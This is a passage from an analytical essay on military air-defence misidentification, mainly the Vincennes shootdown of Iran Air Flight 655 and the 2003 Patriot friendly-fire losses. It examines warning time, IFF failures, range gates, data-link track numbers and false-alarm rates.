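For Flight 655, *D* was 47 nautical miles. Crowe put *d* at about 10 miles. Rogers's missiles were less likely to hit a target closer than that, and American intelligence believed Iranian aircraft had Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles. Crowe gave the closing speed as five to six miles a minute. At 5.5 miles a minute, the crew had (47 − 10)/5.5, or about 6.7 minutes.

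According to Fogarty's report, Rogers had only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle for all of that time. The first hit came 38 seconds after the firing key was turned, and the airliner flew four miles in those seconds.

If the same aircraft had first appeared 150 miles away, the crew would have had (150 − 10)/5.5, or about 25 minutes, which is nearly four times as long. The ratio would be the same at any constant speed. With the aircraft appearing at 06:47, the deadline would have been about 07:12, nine minutes after the guns stopped. An airliner that far out would probably be flying faster, at about 460 knots, but the crew would still have had 18 minutes, and Rogers could have decided after the gun battle ended.

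With 18 or 25 minutes, Rogers could also have asked for help. The aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, in the Gulf of Oman, launched an F-14 and a radar aircraft in the same minute that Flight 655 took off, and with that much time a fighter pilot might have got close enough to look at the airliner. In the time Rogers had, nobody could identify it by sight, and the task force commander could not check the reports from the Vincennes.

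Because the ship was close to the airport, its crew also could not rely on altitude to show that Flight 655 was harmless. Fogarty considered altitude one of the best signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and thought crews would probably not treat anything above 25,000 feet as a threat. But the route from Bandar Abbas was only 123 miles long, and controllers had cleared Flight 655 to climb no higher than 14,000 feet. It was within range of the ship's missiles before it reached that height.

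A more powerful radar could not have given the crew more time to observe Flight 655, because the flight began only 47 miles away. Iran pointed out that Aegis could track aircraft more than 250 nautical miles away, but the range is usually much shorter for low aircraft, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves away beneath them. In ordinary air, the greatest range in nautical miles is roughly 1.23 × (√*a* + √*h*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *h* the height of the aircraft, both in feet. For an antenna 50 feet above the sea, that gives about 46 miles for an aircraft at 900 feet. That day, however, a layer of air close to the sea was guiding radar waves beyond the horizon, which greatly extended the ship's detection range.

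By the same formula, warning can be short even over open water. The radar can detect an aircraft at 150 miles only if it is flying at about 13,000 feet or higher. An attacker at 100 feet would appear at about 21 miles, leaving the crew two minutes at the closing speed used above. Aegis's range gave the crew more time against aircraft flying high, as airliners normally do once they are well away from an airport.

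### What the software and the screens showed

Aegis could label tracks by rules the crew switched on in advance. The automatic identification rule active on 3 July labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Censors removed the upper limits for range and height from the US Department of Defense report, but the lower limits are enough to exclude Flight 655. The airliner never went above 13,500 feet or much faster than 385 knots before the missiles hit, so the software never labelled it hostile. A sailor labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order.

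Two other rules were supposed to alert the crew to approaching aircraft, one at 45 to 55 miles and the other at 15 to 30 miles. As the report describes them, both seem to cover an airliner that appeared at 47 miles and flew towards the ship. Yet the tapes show that nothing set off an automatic alert during the engagement, so the crew's alarm did not start with one. The report does not explain why, and the published descriptions may leave out some of the rules' conditions.

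The displays had more influence on the decision. Rogers and his senior officers sat facing four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a track's position, course and speed on a flat map. Operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to a track. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so to find an aircraft's height, someone had to select its track and read the figure on a small screen at a console.

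The crew's guess about the aircraft was easier to see than the radar's measurement of its height. The large screen showed the label "F-14", while the evidence that the aircraft was climbing appeared on the consoles of those who had selected its track. Rogers had selected the gunboats on his own console, and he normally relied on trained operators to read the small screens. Crowe later saw a mock-up of the room and thought the captain needed a way to separate vital information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays.

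The large screens help to explain why Rogers depended on what others told him, but not why some of them told him the aircraft was descending. Iran noted that at least a dozen people had consoles and that the figures on them were simple. In the ship's radio warnings between 06:49 and 06:52, operators read out heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, so at least some of the crew had the correct information.

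### The dispute over blame

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked well and that stress and mistaken expectations had probably distorted what the crew reported. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, but found no negligence. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, was more critical. He wrote that Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had a small screen in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing. The adviser told the captain, without checking, that it was descending.

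Crist also censured one officer, whose name the public version leaves out. Crowe advised against the censure, and the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, according to papers published with the US Department of Defense report.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a crew that made no mistakes might still have shot down the airliner, which makes the setting and the rules more important than the errors.

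The timing makes it hard to say who was right. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers believed it was an F-14 but held his fire. By the time he turned the key, he had heard that it was descending, but it was also close to the range at which he thought he had to act, and either could have led him to fire.

The best evidence for crew error comes from the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat to his ship. According to Fogarty's report, he considered its course, the lack of fighter radar emissions, past Iranian behaviour and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He could therefore hold fire without recognising the aircraft as an airliner. The difficult setting alone cannot explain why the two captains reached different conclusions.

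However, Carlson had an easier decision because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was going to pass his ship rather than fly straight at it. His crew also had communication problems. Two sailors recognised the track as an airliner and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Carlson later became one of Rogers's sharpest critics. In a 1989 article that the Islamic Republic of Iran quoted at length, he described the Vincennes's behaviour over the previous month as "consistently aggressive" and recalled that someone had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". He thought the crew wanted to prove Aegis in the Gulf. He also thought that their helicopter had been too close to the gunboats, and that Rogers had pressed for permission to fire when he could have let the confrontation subside.

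Iran also cited a report in Aviation Week & Space Technology that American military and industry officials questioned whether an F-14 posed a serious danger to the ship, because the United States had sold Iran a version equipped mainly for air combat. Iran argued that an F-14 with ordinary bombs would have been dangerous only within two miles. Moving the deadline from ten miles to two would have given Rogers about another minute and a half, although his missiles were less reliable at short range. His concern about Maverick missiles had some basis, since Iranian F-4s had used them against a tanker in February and the Navy had warned him that F-14s might carry them too.

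The case against Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, explains why the ship was in a gun battle in Iranian waters at all. He had helped to choose its position, which accounts based on operating conditions tend to take as given.

The chase lost Rogers little time, though. The ship's reported position at 06:10 and its distance from the airliner at impact suggest that the ship had moved only about five miles further north, which the airliner would cover in less than a minute. The fighting probably did more harm, because it occupied Rogers, jammed a gun and made an approaching aircraft look like part of an attack. He was also more cautious towards the aircraft than his critics suggest, since he let it come eight miles past the point where he had said he would fire.

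Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. He argued that its gunboats had started the fight and that its authorities had allowed an airliner to take off from a shared military and civilian airfield and fly into the fighting. He also criticised the pilot for failing to listen to the international distress channel and answer the ship's warnings. Fogarty said only that Iran must share the responsibility.

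Nobody on the Vincennes controlled whether Iran's military warned the Bandar Abbas tower of the fighting. The military had given such warnings on other occasions, and one that morning might have kept the airliner on the ground. But there was little time to give one, because the Vincennes opened fire on the Iranian gunboats only four minutes before the airliner took off. Iran said that its "red alert" procedure for stopping civil flights was meant for Iraqi attacks, since it did not expect a neutral navy to shoot at airliners. However, the gunboats had been confronting merchant ships since early morning, so Iranian forces had some reason to expect trouble before the first shots.

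The criticism of the pilot is weaker. Five of the nine warnings in Fogarty's timeline went out on a military channel that airliners could not receive. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and two sets of controllers to monitor the civil channel. He also found that the Navy's standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing. Crowe's criticism therefore partly assumed that an innocent pilot would hear a warning, know it was meant for him and reply.

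Iran went furthest, arguing that the United States had committed an international crime and that the crew had not misidentified the airliner. The ship had the timetable on board, and a supervisor looked at it when the track appeared. Fogarty's report supports this point, because Flight 655 was due to leave at 09:50 local time and no other airline departure was due until 12:40. Even 27 minutes late, it was by far the best match for the track. In an oral history published by ADST, an American diplomat recalled speculation that the crew had not expected a passenger aircraft in the area, but anyone who had read the timetable should have expected one.

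That shows the crew could easily have identified Flight 655, but not that they did. Before firing, they told other ships on recorded radio channels that the aircraft was an F-14, and 25 minutes later they reported having shot one down. If they knew it was an airliner, they were pretending in all of these messages, and Iran offered no direct evidence of that.

Some of Iran's supporting claims conflict with the American record. Iran said that the Elmer Montgomery had treated the aircraft as commercial, but according to Fogarty's report that ship never detected it on radar. Iran also inferred that Aegis could recognise types of aircraft because the Vincennes had correctly addressed an Iranian patrol plane as a P-3. According to the report, that plane was on a routine patrol that the Vincennes was already monitoring, and the ship's radar operators could not tell how large an object was. They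 therefore could not use size to distinguish an Airbus A300 from an F-14, although the Airbus is nearly three times as long.

Iran had a stronger argument about the warnings the United States had given pilots. In a 1984 notice, the United States warned that aircraft within five miles of an American ship and below 2,000 feet might be at risk. The missiles hit Flight 655 eight miles away, at 13,500 feet. By Iran's own account, a 1987 notice added that aircraft could also be at risk if they failed to answer a request for identification, so staying outside the earlier limits no longer guaranteed safety. But a pilot could comply with this notice only if he knew a ship was calling him.

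Iran asked the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, to condemn the United States. In March 1989 the council instead deplored the airliner's accidental destruction after "errors in identification of the aircraft", according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). The American representative called the decision balanced. Iran's representative said it would pave the way for more such violence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

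ICAO's investigators found nothing wrong with the airliner's crew. According to *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), the pilots were properly qualified and the aircraft made a normal commercial climb. Only one of the ships' radio messages identified the flight specifically enough for its pilot to know it was meant for him. The Sides sent that warning 39 seconds before the missile hit, by Iran's timing, and the pilot was talking to Bandar Abbas for eleven of those seconds.

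The inquiry also found that American warships had not coordinated with civil air traffic controllers in the Gulf, and that the Vincennes could not listen to the airliner's conversations with them, which might have revealed what it was. Iran disputed the second finding because the Pentagon's own report said that the ship had a suitable radio. Both accounts may be partly right. According to the US Department of Defense, each ship had only one such radio, which it kept on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so the captain, who had seven minutes, could not have used it to check with a control tower.

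ICAO's explanation fits well with one based on operating conditions, but it adds a failure of coordination that a study of Aegis alone could miss. Controllers on both sides of the Gulf knew the flight's route, height and transponder code before it took off, but the Navy had no arrangement for getting that information to its ships in time. With one, even seven minutes might have been enough to identify the aircraft.

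The International Court of Justice never decided between these accounts, because Iran and the United States settled the case in 1996.

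## Identification signals and data links that were assumed to work

Controllers assigned Flight 655 the Mode 3 transponder code 6760. The airliner's transponder sent it in answer to every query from before take-off until the missiles hit, and the Vincennes received it. Several of the ship's crew still believed that the aircraft had sent a military code used by Iranian F-14s. In 2003, a Patriot crew queried a British Tornado and got no answer.

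### How an IFF exchange works

An IFF exchange begins when an interrogator, a transmitter that usually works alongside the radar, sends a few pulses at 1,030 megahertz, spaced to indicate the mode. If the aircraft's transponder is set to answer in that mode, it sends back a train of pulses at 1,090 megahertz. In Mode 3, these pulses represent four digits from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. A companion query, Mode C, returns the aircraft's altitude. In Mode 4, only a transponder holding the current encryption key can answer correctly. A correct answer shows that the aircraft has a friendly key, but not which aircraft it is.

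The equipment then has to locate the source of the answer. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and the delay gives the distance, *c*(*t* − *t*₀)/2, where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between query and answer, and *t*₀ is the few microseconds the transponder takes to respond. Ignoring *t*₀, an answer from 47 nautical miles away arrives after about 0.58 milliseconds, and one from 34 nautical miles away after about 0.42. A computer can then compare the position with its radar tracks and attach the code to the track that matches.

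Crews concluded from these exchanges that an object that did not reply was not a friend, and that any code they received came from the aircraft they were watching. Both conclusions are usually right, but a reply can also be missing because the transponder has no power, holds an old key or is answering another interrogator, because part of the airframe is blocking its antenna, or because the interrogator is faulty. A code is evidence about a particular aircraft only if a person or computer has matched the reply's bearing and delay to the right track.

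### The Tornado's silence

Before ZG710's engines started, ground crew tested its IFF in Mode 4, and it passed. Procedures did not require them to test the other modes. An RAF Rapier missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft did not report the Tornado or log a fault. In flight, the navigator checked the IFF switches at the proper times.

None of the checks listed in the Ministry of Defence summary showed that the transponder was working in the air. The ground test could not reveal a fault that began after the engines started. The Rapier unit's clean log could mean that the Tornado had answered or that nobody had queried it. The switches showed what the navigator had selected, whether or not the equipment had power.

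The RAF board found no firm evidence that ZG710's IFF had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. That left a fault, most likely a loss of power with no cockpit warning. Flight International (2004) reports that the equipment seemed to the crew to be working normally. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading, so a warning light alone might not have saved the crew.

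After reviewing the board's findings, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for a check in which every aircraft would answer a query from a control authority after take-off. This would test the transponder, its power supply and its antenna together, in flight. No check on ZG710 is known to have done that.

The Patriot battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the battery's equipment with the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft over Iraq also used. The board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

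Whether loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped the battery identify ZG710 depends on the fault in the Tornado's transponder. Mode 1 is a useful backup when a transponder has the wrong key, because it does not need one. If the whole transponder had lost power, which the board thought most likely and the lack of any recorded response suggests, the battery would have received no reply even with the codes loaded. The board did not say in its summary whether the suspected power failure would have disabled both modes.

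The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the self-defence rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The safety of aircrew near a Patriot battery therefore depended partly on an IFF transponder that they could not test from the cockpit.

### Mode 4 across the theatre

Unreliable IFF was a problem beyond the Tornado shootdown. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that weak IFF between coalition aircraft and Patriot was still a "chink in our armour", and that many coalition aircraft could meet Patriot's criteria for engagement. The Ministry of Defence said the Tornado was lost in "unique circumstances", according to Flight International, and the combination of faults may well have been unique.

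The US Army's lessons-learned centre reached a similar view within months of the war. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the centre rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". In exercises and tests in the region, crews had positively identified too few aircraft, and there were "too many points of failure".

One of these was overload. A transponder can handle only one query at a time and ignores others for a moment after it answers. According to the briefing, so many stations queried aircraft in earlier tests and exercises that the aircraft's transponders jammed. Adding batteries to an area adds queries, so even a working transponder may miss some. A crew that gets no answer cannot tell whether the transponder is overloaded or broken, though a repeated query may get through.

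The Defense Science Board judged Mode 4's performance in the war very poor. It said even a small failure rate would have mattered because, with 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

The board's published summary gives no failure rate for transponders. If the transponder had not answered on one flight in 100, there would have been 410 such friendly flights in the war, or about 45 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

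For Patriot to classify a track as a missile, the track had to fly like one and fail to answer IFF. If *N* friendly aircraft pass a battery, a share *q* of them fly for a time like a missile, and a share *f* fail to answer, then about *Nqf* of them will meet both criteria, provided the two are unrelated. IFF misses one of every 100 friendly aircraft that fly like missiles when *f* is one in 100, but 20 when *f* is one in five. Very broad flight criteria raise *q*, so they are tolerable only while *f* is very small, and in 2003 the Army had reason to believe that it was not.

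### A military code on an airliner

The Vincennes had the opposite problem. Its crew thought they had received a code in Mode 2, a military mode, from Flight 655, which could not have sent one. The airliner carried a standard civil transponder, and Airbus told American investigators that it had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode 2.

Once a minute, the ship's Aegis system automatically sent IFF queries to every air track more than five miles away and attached each answer to the track it matched. According to the US Department of Defense, the only identifying code it ever held for Flight 655 was 6760 in Mode 3. Operators could also send their own queries with a remote control indicator, which displayed the codes that came back. The computer did not always match these codes to a track, so the operator had to judge which aircraft had sent them.

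The indicator accepted replies only from within a band of distance called the range gate. Distance is measured by the delay of the reply, so the gate was a short listening period after each query. An operator who selected an aircraft had to set the gate to its distance and then, as the aircraft flew, keep moving the gate by hand because it did not follow the selected track.

Fogarty's team concluded that the ship's identification supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate, which set the distance from which the system accepted transponder replies, stayed near the airport. By then the airliner's replies were arriving too early to be accepted, while those from aircraft on the airfield arrived at the right time.

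Direction did not distinguish them either. The airliner was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, so its bearing stayed at about 025 degrees for the first few minutes. An antenna pointed at the airliner was also pointed at the airfield behind it.

In ordinary air, a signal from the ground at Bandar Abbas would not have reached the ship. The airport was 47 miles away, and the formula for radar range gives a limit of about 13 nautical miles between a ship's antenna 50 feet above the sea and an aircraft's antenna 15 feet off the ground. But that morning a duct, the layer of air that extended the ship's radar range, reached from the surface up to about 485 feet. A second duct, caused by evaporation from the sea, reached about 78 feet. The Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas concluded that the ship's IFF signals would have travelled much further than usual in these conditions.

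When the supervisor's indicator showed Mode 2 code 1100, the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 because American intelligence had linked that code with Iranian F-14s, but Fogarty thought an F-4 or a C-130 transport could also have sent it.

This explanation fits the equipment and the weather, but nobody could confirm it. The code does not appear in the data recovered from the ship's tapes, and General Crist called the source plausible but unverified. The witnesses also disagreed on when the code appeared. The supervisor placed it three or four minutes before the engagement, when the airliner was at 9,000 feet. Another operator remembered a single Mode 2 reply at 20 miles, less than two minutes before the missiles hit. With the later timing, a gate left behind in the first 90 seconds explains the code only if nobody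 had reset the gate since.

The crew's memory for codes was poor. Several of them remembered the airliner's Mode 3 code as 6675, which the tapes contradict. Fogarty also mentioned an Iranian C-130 that was answering with code 11 in Mode 1, which an operator might have misread as 1100 in Mode 2. But the C-130 took off around the time the ship fired its missiles, so it could explain the early reports only if it had been answering from the ground.

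After hearing the report of a Mode 2 answer, the tactical information coordinator, one of the sailors following the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 answer. This was a reason to ask where the Mode 2 answer had come from, though it did not prove that answer wrong, because an F-14 pilot could have switched off his Mode 2 in the meantime. The coordinator remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

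Admiral Crowe thought the F-14 label had made little difference. He pointed out that an attacker might answer in Mode 3 as a disguise, or not answer at all. Iranian F-4s had not answered in any mode when they threatened American ships on 18 April 1988. Fogarty likewise considered Mode 3 the least reliable mode for identification, because any aircraft can use it.

Treating the two modes differently made some sense, because a military aircraft can send a civil code but Flight 655 could not send a Mode 2 code. A real Mode 2 reply would have ruled out an airliner, so it was crucial to know whether the reply came from the aircraft the crew was tracking. Crowe's argument explains why a civil code could not clear the airliner, but it does not justify the crew's confidence in a military code they had received once or perhaps twice.

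The sailors on the Sides who recognised the airliner made better use of the civil code. One queried the aircraft and read its Mode 3 code as 6707 and its height as 7,000 feet. He had slightly misread the code, but another sailor recognised it as part of the "6700 block". The Navy had given ships in the Gulf no official list of the codes that airlines used. Crews relied on notes passed from ship to ship, and some airliners changed codes while crossing the Gulf.

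Unlike the Tornado's silence, the stray code appeared without any equipment failing. The aircraft at Bandar Abbas answered a query, the duct carried the answer, and the indicator displayed what came through its gate. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013), a study of the Tornado's loss, uses a theory of accidents that covers such cases. Under this theory, serious accidents can come from interactions between parts that are all working, and most happen when a controller's model of the situation does not match reality.

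Both crews mistook the state of their own side's equipment for a fact about the target. The Tornado looked more like a missile because its transponder was not working, and the airliner looked like a fighter because the range gate had been left at the wrong distance. Each crew needed information about the signal exchange itself, such as whether the aircraft had answered any interrogation that day or how far away the Mode 2 code had come from, but neither had it in front of them. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

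### A battery without its communications

A crew that cannot trust its own IFF can still ask another unit to identify an aircraft. The battery that shot down the Tornado could not easily do this because it was without its communications equipment. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had both voice and data links.

The crew therefore had little beyond their own radar picture. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and could not see how other units had labelled them. The RAF board thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as friendly, even though its IFF was not working. A shared picture would presumably have shown that the aircraft had crossed from Iraq as one of a pair, in a larger group of coalition aircraft, and so could not be a newly launched missile.

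The missing equipment may also have caused the battery's other IFF problem. The board believed that the crew might have found it harder to get the Mode 1 codes without voice and data connections to headquarters. If so, missing one set of equipment deprived the crew of both a backup to Mode 4 and the means of asking for help when Mode 4 failed. A planner who counted these as separate protections would have overestimated the Tornado's safety.

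The relay may have been too slow to save the aircraft. The crew had about a minute, and a question would have had to go through another battery to headquarters and back. Headquarters might also have had to ask the air force. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries, with liaison staff in both headquarters. If the crew had already had the picture on their screen, they would not have needed these steps.

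The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence whether or not its communications were working. In a later lessons-learned briefing, the Army urged commanders to make "every effort" to keep batteries from operating autonomously.

### Shared air pictures

Even fully equipped batteries knew less about the airspace around them than their commanders supposed. The Defense Science Board listed the lack of situational awareness across Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft as the second major shortfall it found. It wrote that people tended to assume these systems routinely exchanged data, matched their tracks and used one another's information. The Board believed the forces were "a long way" from that, and that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

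To share a picture of the airspace, units need a radio link and must agree which of their tracks are the same object. Two radars never measure exactly the same position, and any error in a unit's own location or alignment shifts all its tracks. Matching that is too strict shows one aircraft as two, while matching that is too loose merges two aircraft into one, and one of them may get the other's label. According to the board, the 2003 forces lacked the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design needed for a shared picture.

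Government Executive similarly reported from the Army's briefing that communications were still a "choke point" and that not every unit had continuous access to the air picture sent over the data links. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the magazine that the underlying problem was combining data from many different sensors. In 1995 he had reported that American forces used different message formats, terms and methods of matching tracks.

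More data links would not always have helped, because links can also spread mistaken labels, as they did among the Patriot units tracking White's jet.

There was a similar risk in the Gulf in 1988, where American warships and radar aircraft shared tracks over a naval data link called Link 11. At 06:51 the Vincennes told the carrier Forrestal by voice that track 4131 was an F-14, and the Forrestal replied that it held the track. The carrier's radar aircraft never detected Flight 655 with its own equipment and showed it only as a symbol received over the link. The Forrestal was in the Gulf of Oman, so its symbol presumably also came from the ships near the airliner. If so, its reply showed only that it was receiving the Vincennes's data and did not independently confirm the identification.

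The task force commander had even less information because Link 11 was not working aboard his flagship in Bahrain. He therefore could not check the Vincennes's radio reports before he agreed that Rogers could fire.

At 06:54 the Vincennes's computers sent other ships the airliner's correct altitude, 12,500 feet and then 13,000, while people aboard the Vincennes were reporting that it was descending. With a working link, the commander could have seen the steady climb, which might have led him to question what he heard by voice, although he would have had only seconds to say so.

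### The reused track number

After the investigation, Rogers offered another explanation for the reports of a descent. He thought someone had looked up the right number but got data for the wrong aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis by a US Air Force captain, sets out this claim in detail, based on interviews with Rogers.

On Link 11, each ship numbers new tracks from its own block so that no two aircraft have the same number. The Vincennes's block ran from 4400 to 4576. When two ships report the same aircraft, Aegis automatically matches the reports, keeps one number and frees the other for reuse. According to Dotterway, it does this without alerting the operators.

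The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, a number from outside its own block of track numbers. Within about a minute, the Vincennes's computers had matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474. All of this happened before the first radio warning.

When the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link at 06:51, it was reporting a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles from the Vincennes, as track 4474. Rogers said the aircraft was an American A-6 attack jet, which the destroyer USS Spruance had numbered 4474 by coincidence, and that it was descending and accelerating as it checked in with a radar aircraft.

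Rogers said that when the airliner was 20 miles away, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" without knowing that its number had changed. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and the console displayed the A-6. Rogers was then told that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The ship's tapes confirm part of this. At 06:52 an operator at the FC-1 console called up track 4474 for five seconds. The table compares what he would have seen with the airliner's true figures and with what the crew later remembered.

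| | Flight 655 in its last minute (tapes) | Track 4474 at 06:52 (tapes) | Crew's memories of the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (nautical miles) | 8 to 15 | 110 | 6 to 15 |
| Height (feet) | 11,000 to 13,500 | 11,900 | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 |
| Speed (knots) | 371 to 385 | 448 | 445 to 450 |

The speeds are the best evidence for Rogers. Two of the crew remembered an aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report after the engagement gave 445. The airliner never flew that fast, but the A-6 did. One operator also remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away. It was actually at 8,400 feet there, but the A-6 was at 11,900 feet at about that time.

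The speeds could still be a coincidence. An operator on the Sides remembered the airliner flying at 480 knots soon after take-off, when its actual speed was about 230, and nobody has suggested that he looked up the wrong track.

Dotterway went further and used statistics to argue that the crew had described two aircraft. She collected 18 remembered heights from 12 crew members. Seven were close to the heights on the tapes, nine were far off, and two fitted neither pattern. Height and range on the tapes were almost perfectly correlated (−0.997), but the correlation fell to −0.293 when she included the reading from FC-1.

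The correlation proves little. A reading from 110 miles away belongs to another aircraft, and including it would weaken the pattern whether or not anyone had confused the two. The remembered heights are more useful, but their timing counts against her conclusion. Eight of the nine wrong heights date from 06:53 or later, six of them from 06:54. According to the tapes, track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, which cannot have been later than about 06:53:45. Rogers first received wrong information at about that time.

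The heights do not fit well either. To get from 11,900 feet to the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered, the A-6 would have had to descend at more than 6,000 feet a minute for those 40 seconds, a steep dive for a jet that was only checking in. Fogarty's simpler explanation for one of the 7,800-foot memories was that the airliner passed through that height about half a minute after the missile hit it.

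The claim also doesn't easily explain why the tactical information coordinator, who did most of the reporting, repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending. He remembered its number changing to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away, so he had no obvious reason to look up 4474. A sailor who looked up 4474 should have noticed that the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and that the Manchester had reported it as friendly, although he might have missed this in five seconds.

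Fogarty's report ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131. But Rogers's claim was about 4474, which had been assigned to two aircraft in turn, and the report did not properly address it. The investigation's timeline records both uses of 4474, but its published opinions do not discuss how the second might have affected the crew's reports.

A complete answer is impossible, because the tapes do not cover the displays of Rogers and his two senior officers, and the published timeline has no testimony from the operator at FC-1. That operator may have passed on the A-6's speed or height, which may have helped persuade others that Flight 655 was attacking. His five-second look is unlikely to have produced the repeated reports of a descent that followed. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

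## Crowded airspace and the default label of hostile

When a crew cannot identify an aircraft from its IFF replies or other units' data, they have to consider what it is likely to be, which depends on what else is flying. If dozens of enemy missiles are incoming and few friendly aircraft are up, almost anything that flies like a missile is one. But many of the objects that look like missiles will be friendly aircraft when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

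The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but seemed "a poor match to the conditions" of 2003. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or nearly 1,400 a day, while Patriot crews engaged a ballistic missile about once every three days. The coalition had about 60 batteries in the region, so most crews presumably never fired at a ballistic missile.

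### Two error rates for the same shootdowns

If each of the 60 batteries had observed all 41,000 sorties, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Two of them ended in a shootdown, a rate of about 8 in 10 million. But Hawley counted only 11 Patriot engagements by US units, and those two shootdowns were 18 percent of them.

Both figures are correct. The smaller is the risk to a friendly aircraft each time a battery observes it, and the larger is the chance that any given launch is at a friendly aircraft. Patriot could therefore look extremely safe or alarming, depending on whether its errors were counted per flight or per launch.

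The 18 percent figure also combines two kinds of alarm. Crews launched at ten supposed ballistic missiles, one of which was a friendly jet, and at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles was no evidence that its anti-radiation alarms were reliable.

The figure of 8 in 10 million is the lowest the risk could have been, because most flights never came within view of most batteries. If the average sortie came within view of three batteries, there were 123,000 encounters and the rate was about 16 in a million, or 20 times higher. The encounters were not independent, since a jet misidentified by one battery was more likely to be misidentified by the next, as White's was. Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the true average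 could plausibly have been anything from one shootdown every four such wars to seven per war.

### What one alarm was worth

The more friendly flights there are for each missile, the smaller the proportion of alarms that are real. Let *m* be the number of missiles, *s* the share of them that set off an alarm, *a* the number of friendly flights and *f* the share of those flights that set off a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the proportion of alarms that are real is then *ms*/(*ms* + *af*).

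The table assumes that Patriot recognises every missile, so *s* is 1. It compares the traffic of 2003 with an imaginary raid in which 50 missiles arrive while 50 friendly aircraft are flying.

| Friendly flights that look like missiles | Real alarms in the raid | False alarms in 2003 traffic | Real alarms in 2003 traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 41 | 18% |
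| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.99% | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

In each row, the computer is equally accurate in both settings. If it mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, a crew in the raid could fire at every alarm and almost never be wrong, but in the traffic of 2003, friendly aircraft would cause more than four alarms in five.

Nobody has published the actual false-alarm rate. Counting only the two shootdowns would give a rate of about one flight in 20,000, with 82 percent of alarms real, but crews held fire at many other false tracks. If the fifteen missiles on Echo Battery's screen the day after White's death were all false, adding them lowers the share of real alarms to about a third. Some of these tracks may not have come from aircraft, but they still made alarms less believable. Crews also let some real Iraqi missiles pass, and counting those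 would raise the share.

According to Hawley, Patriot's users believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. If they had been right, *f* would have been zero and every alarm would have been real, however many friendly aircraft were flying. A crew who believed this had no reason to think about traffic.

The calculations average over a whole month and a whole theatre, but a crew has to judge one track in one place. The batteries near Karbala had been warned to expect heavy missile attacks, so an alarm there was more likely to be real than the calculated average.

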